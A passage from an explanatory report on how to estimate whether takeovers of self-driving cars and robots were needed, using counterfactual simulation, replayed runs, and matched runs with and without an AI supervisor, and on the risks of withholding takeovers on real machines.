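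1. They started a simulation from the car's position and motion just before the disengagement, using its sensor recordings and the same version of its software.
2. They checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users.
3. Where it did, they replaced the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would brake or swerve.
4. If there was still contact, they estimated how severe it would have been.

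There were 29 simulated contacts. The third step prevents false collisions. Suppose a car slows for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, and the operator takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind never needs to brake, so a simulation without the takeover that replayed that driver's recorded movement could show a rear-end collision that braking would have prevented.

This model of other people is also the method's main weakness. In the published results, each simulated person responds in one fixed way, and Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive. The simulated car also has to behave like the real one, so Waymo compares simulated maneuvers such as hard braking with tests on a closed course, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Even when the car would not have hit anything without the takeover, the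 takeover may still have prevented a near miss.

*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) tested whether interventions on a simulated warehouse robot were needed. A supervisor that learned its rules from a language model could tell the robot to find a new route, wait or call a person. After each run, the software replayed it with one order removed and counted that order as needed if the robot then failed or arrived clearly later. Only 41% of the supervisor's orders were needed, compared with 67% for hand-written rules that acted only after a specific sign of failure. Many of the supervisor's unneeded orders were waits behind pedestrians who would have moved anyway. These waits had looked successful because the robot nearly always got going again, so a good outcome in a log is weak evidence that an intervention helped.

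In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restored simulated robot-arm runs to many intermediate points and tried different responses from each. Among 66 failed runs by one policy, they found only 14 with a point from which the policy was likely enough to succeed by continuing. With a scripted recovery movement, they found such a point in 33 of the 66. Whether a takeover is worthwhile therefore depends on what the person does as well as on what the robot would have done.

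They also calculated how many false alarms are tolerable if each alarm stops the robot and resets the scene, counting a reset as equal to ten typical successful runs. With policies that failed 11% to 14% of the time, even a monitor that caught every failure at the start could interrupt only 2.0% to 3.3% of the runs that would have succeeded before the resets lost more than they saved.

A simulated replay can get contact wrong, which could make an unneeded takeover look essential. On five simulated tasks with thin-walled containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained a physics error of the kind SimuGuard detects. For a hidden slip, the replay's result would also depend on friction between the gripper and the object, which the log probably doesn't record.

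Engineers can avoid these problems by rebuilding the real scene. In *Mulligan* (2026), operators produce training data by returning a scene to its recorded starting state after a failure and then demonstrating the whole task. Engineers could use the same reset to let the robot try again without a takeover, several times if possible.

### Matched runs with and without a supervisor

*Body and Soul* tested its AI supervisor, RoboHarness-Zero, with matched runs. It ran a policy in 200 simulated household scenes from 50 tasks, once alone and once with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supervising, from the same starting state. The supervisor normally checked the camera images every eight seconds of simulated time. If the robot stalled or went for the wrong object, the supervisor first reworded the instruction. After two confirmed physical failures in the same step, or sooner after something like a dropped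 object, it could briefly move the robot itself before returning control to the policy.

| | Succeeded with supervisor | Failed with supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeded alone** | 104 | 11 |
| **Failed alone** | 37 | 48 |

The supervisor rescued 37 of the 85 scenes that the policy had failed alone, or 43.5%, and overall success rose from 57.5% to 70.5%.

Matched runs also give rough values for *s* and *f*, the chance of an intervention when the robot would have succeeded without one. The supervisor intervened in 73 of the 85 scenes that the policy had failed alone, so *s* is about 0.86. It also intervened in 23 of the 115 that the policy had completed alone, so *f* is 0.20. A log of the supervised runs would have shown 96 scenes with interventions, but not which 23 of them the policy could complete by itself.

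Those 23 include all 11 losses, but this doesn't show that the interventions caused them. The researchers ran a control that had no AI supervisor and simply repeated the original instruction every eight seconds. It failed in the same 11 scenes and in 8 others that the policy had completed alone, so the policy's success in these scenes may have been fragile. In seven of the 11 losses, the researchers found a problem with the supervision, such as a takeover that used up about half the available steps. They attributed the other four to an earlier policy error or could not determine the cause.

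The control also completed 17 of the 85 scenes that the policy had failed, so some of the 37 rescues may have been luck. One pair of runs per scene is enough to compare overall rates, but judging a particular intervention would take several runs with it and several without it.

An AI supervisor is only a partial stand-in for a person. RoboHarness-Zero checks images at intervals and follows fixed rules about when it may take over, while a human operator can watch continuously and act on intuition. The simulated robot can also wait for the AI model's answers, which took up 87% of the running time. If a real bottle were tipping, an answer that late would be useless. Unlike a human operator, the AI doesn't get bored late in a shift or take over early because someone might get hurt. The results also depend on the AI model used. GPT-6.1 Sol rescued only 23 scenes, though it preserved 103 of the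 policy's 115 successes, almost as many as Astra. The values of *s* and *f* therefore don't transfer to human operators, but the same design would work with human operators.

### Withholding a takeover on a real machine

The most direct test would be to tell operators not to take over and see whether the robot fails, but this is unacceptable where a failure could injure someone. In the three-condition example, only about 6% of the takeovers for fast motion near a person were needed, but withholding 100 of them would still lead to the robot hitting a person about six times. Waymo's trained operators could take over at any time.

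Engineers can often remove the danger and keep most of the test. They can use cold water instead of hot, as in the paired bottle tests. They can also replace the person with a padded dummy, limit the arm's speed and force, and keep someone at the emergency stop with a written rule for when to press it. But each safeguard can change the result. For example, a slower arm may tip fewer bottles, and a dummy doesn't step back as a person might.

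Where the worst outcome is a broken cup, a company could randomly withhold one in ten takeovers, if the cups' owner and anyone nearby had agreed. This would supply the completed cases needed to correct for selective labels. Withholding ten takeovers prompted by hidden slips would break about nine cups. The results for cups would not apply to a pan of boiling water that slips in the same way.

Some evidence can be collected without withholding help, such as recordings in which a robot requested help but resolved the problem before anyone answered. Audits and second reviewers also leave operators free to act, but they involve watching recordings of people who may not expect to be watched.

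When a robot arm moves fast beside a cook, there may be no safe way to let it continue without a takeover in the doubtful cases. The failure rate could then still be anywhere in the wide range calculated earlier. A simulation can narrow that range only if it predicts the movements of both the cook and the arm.
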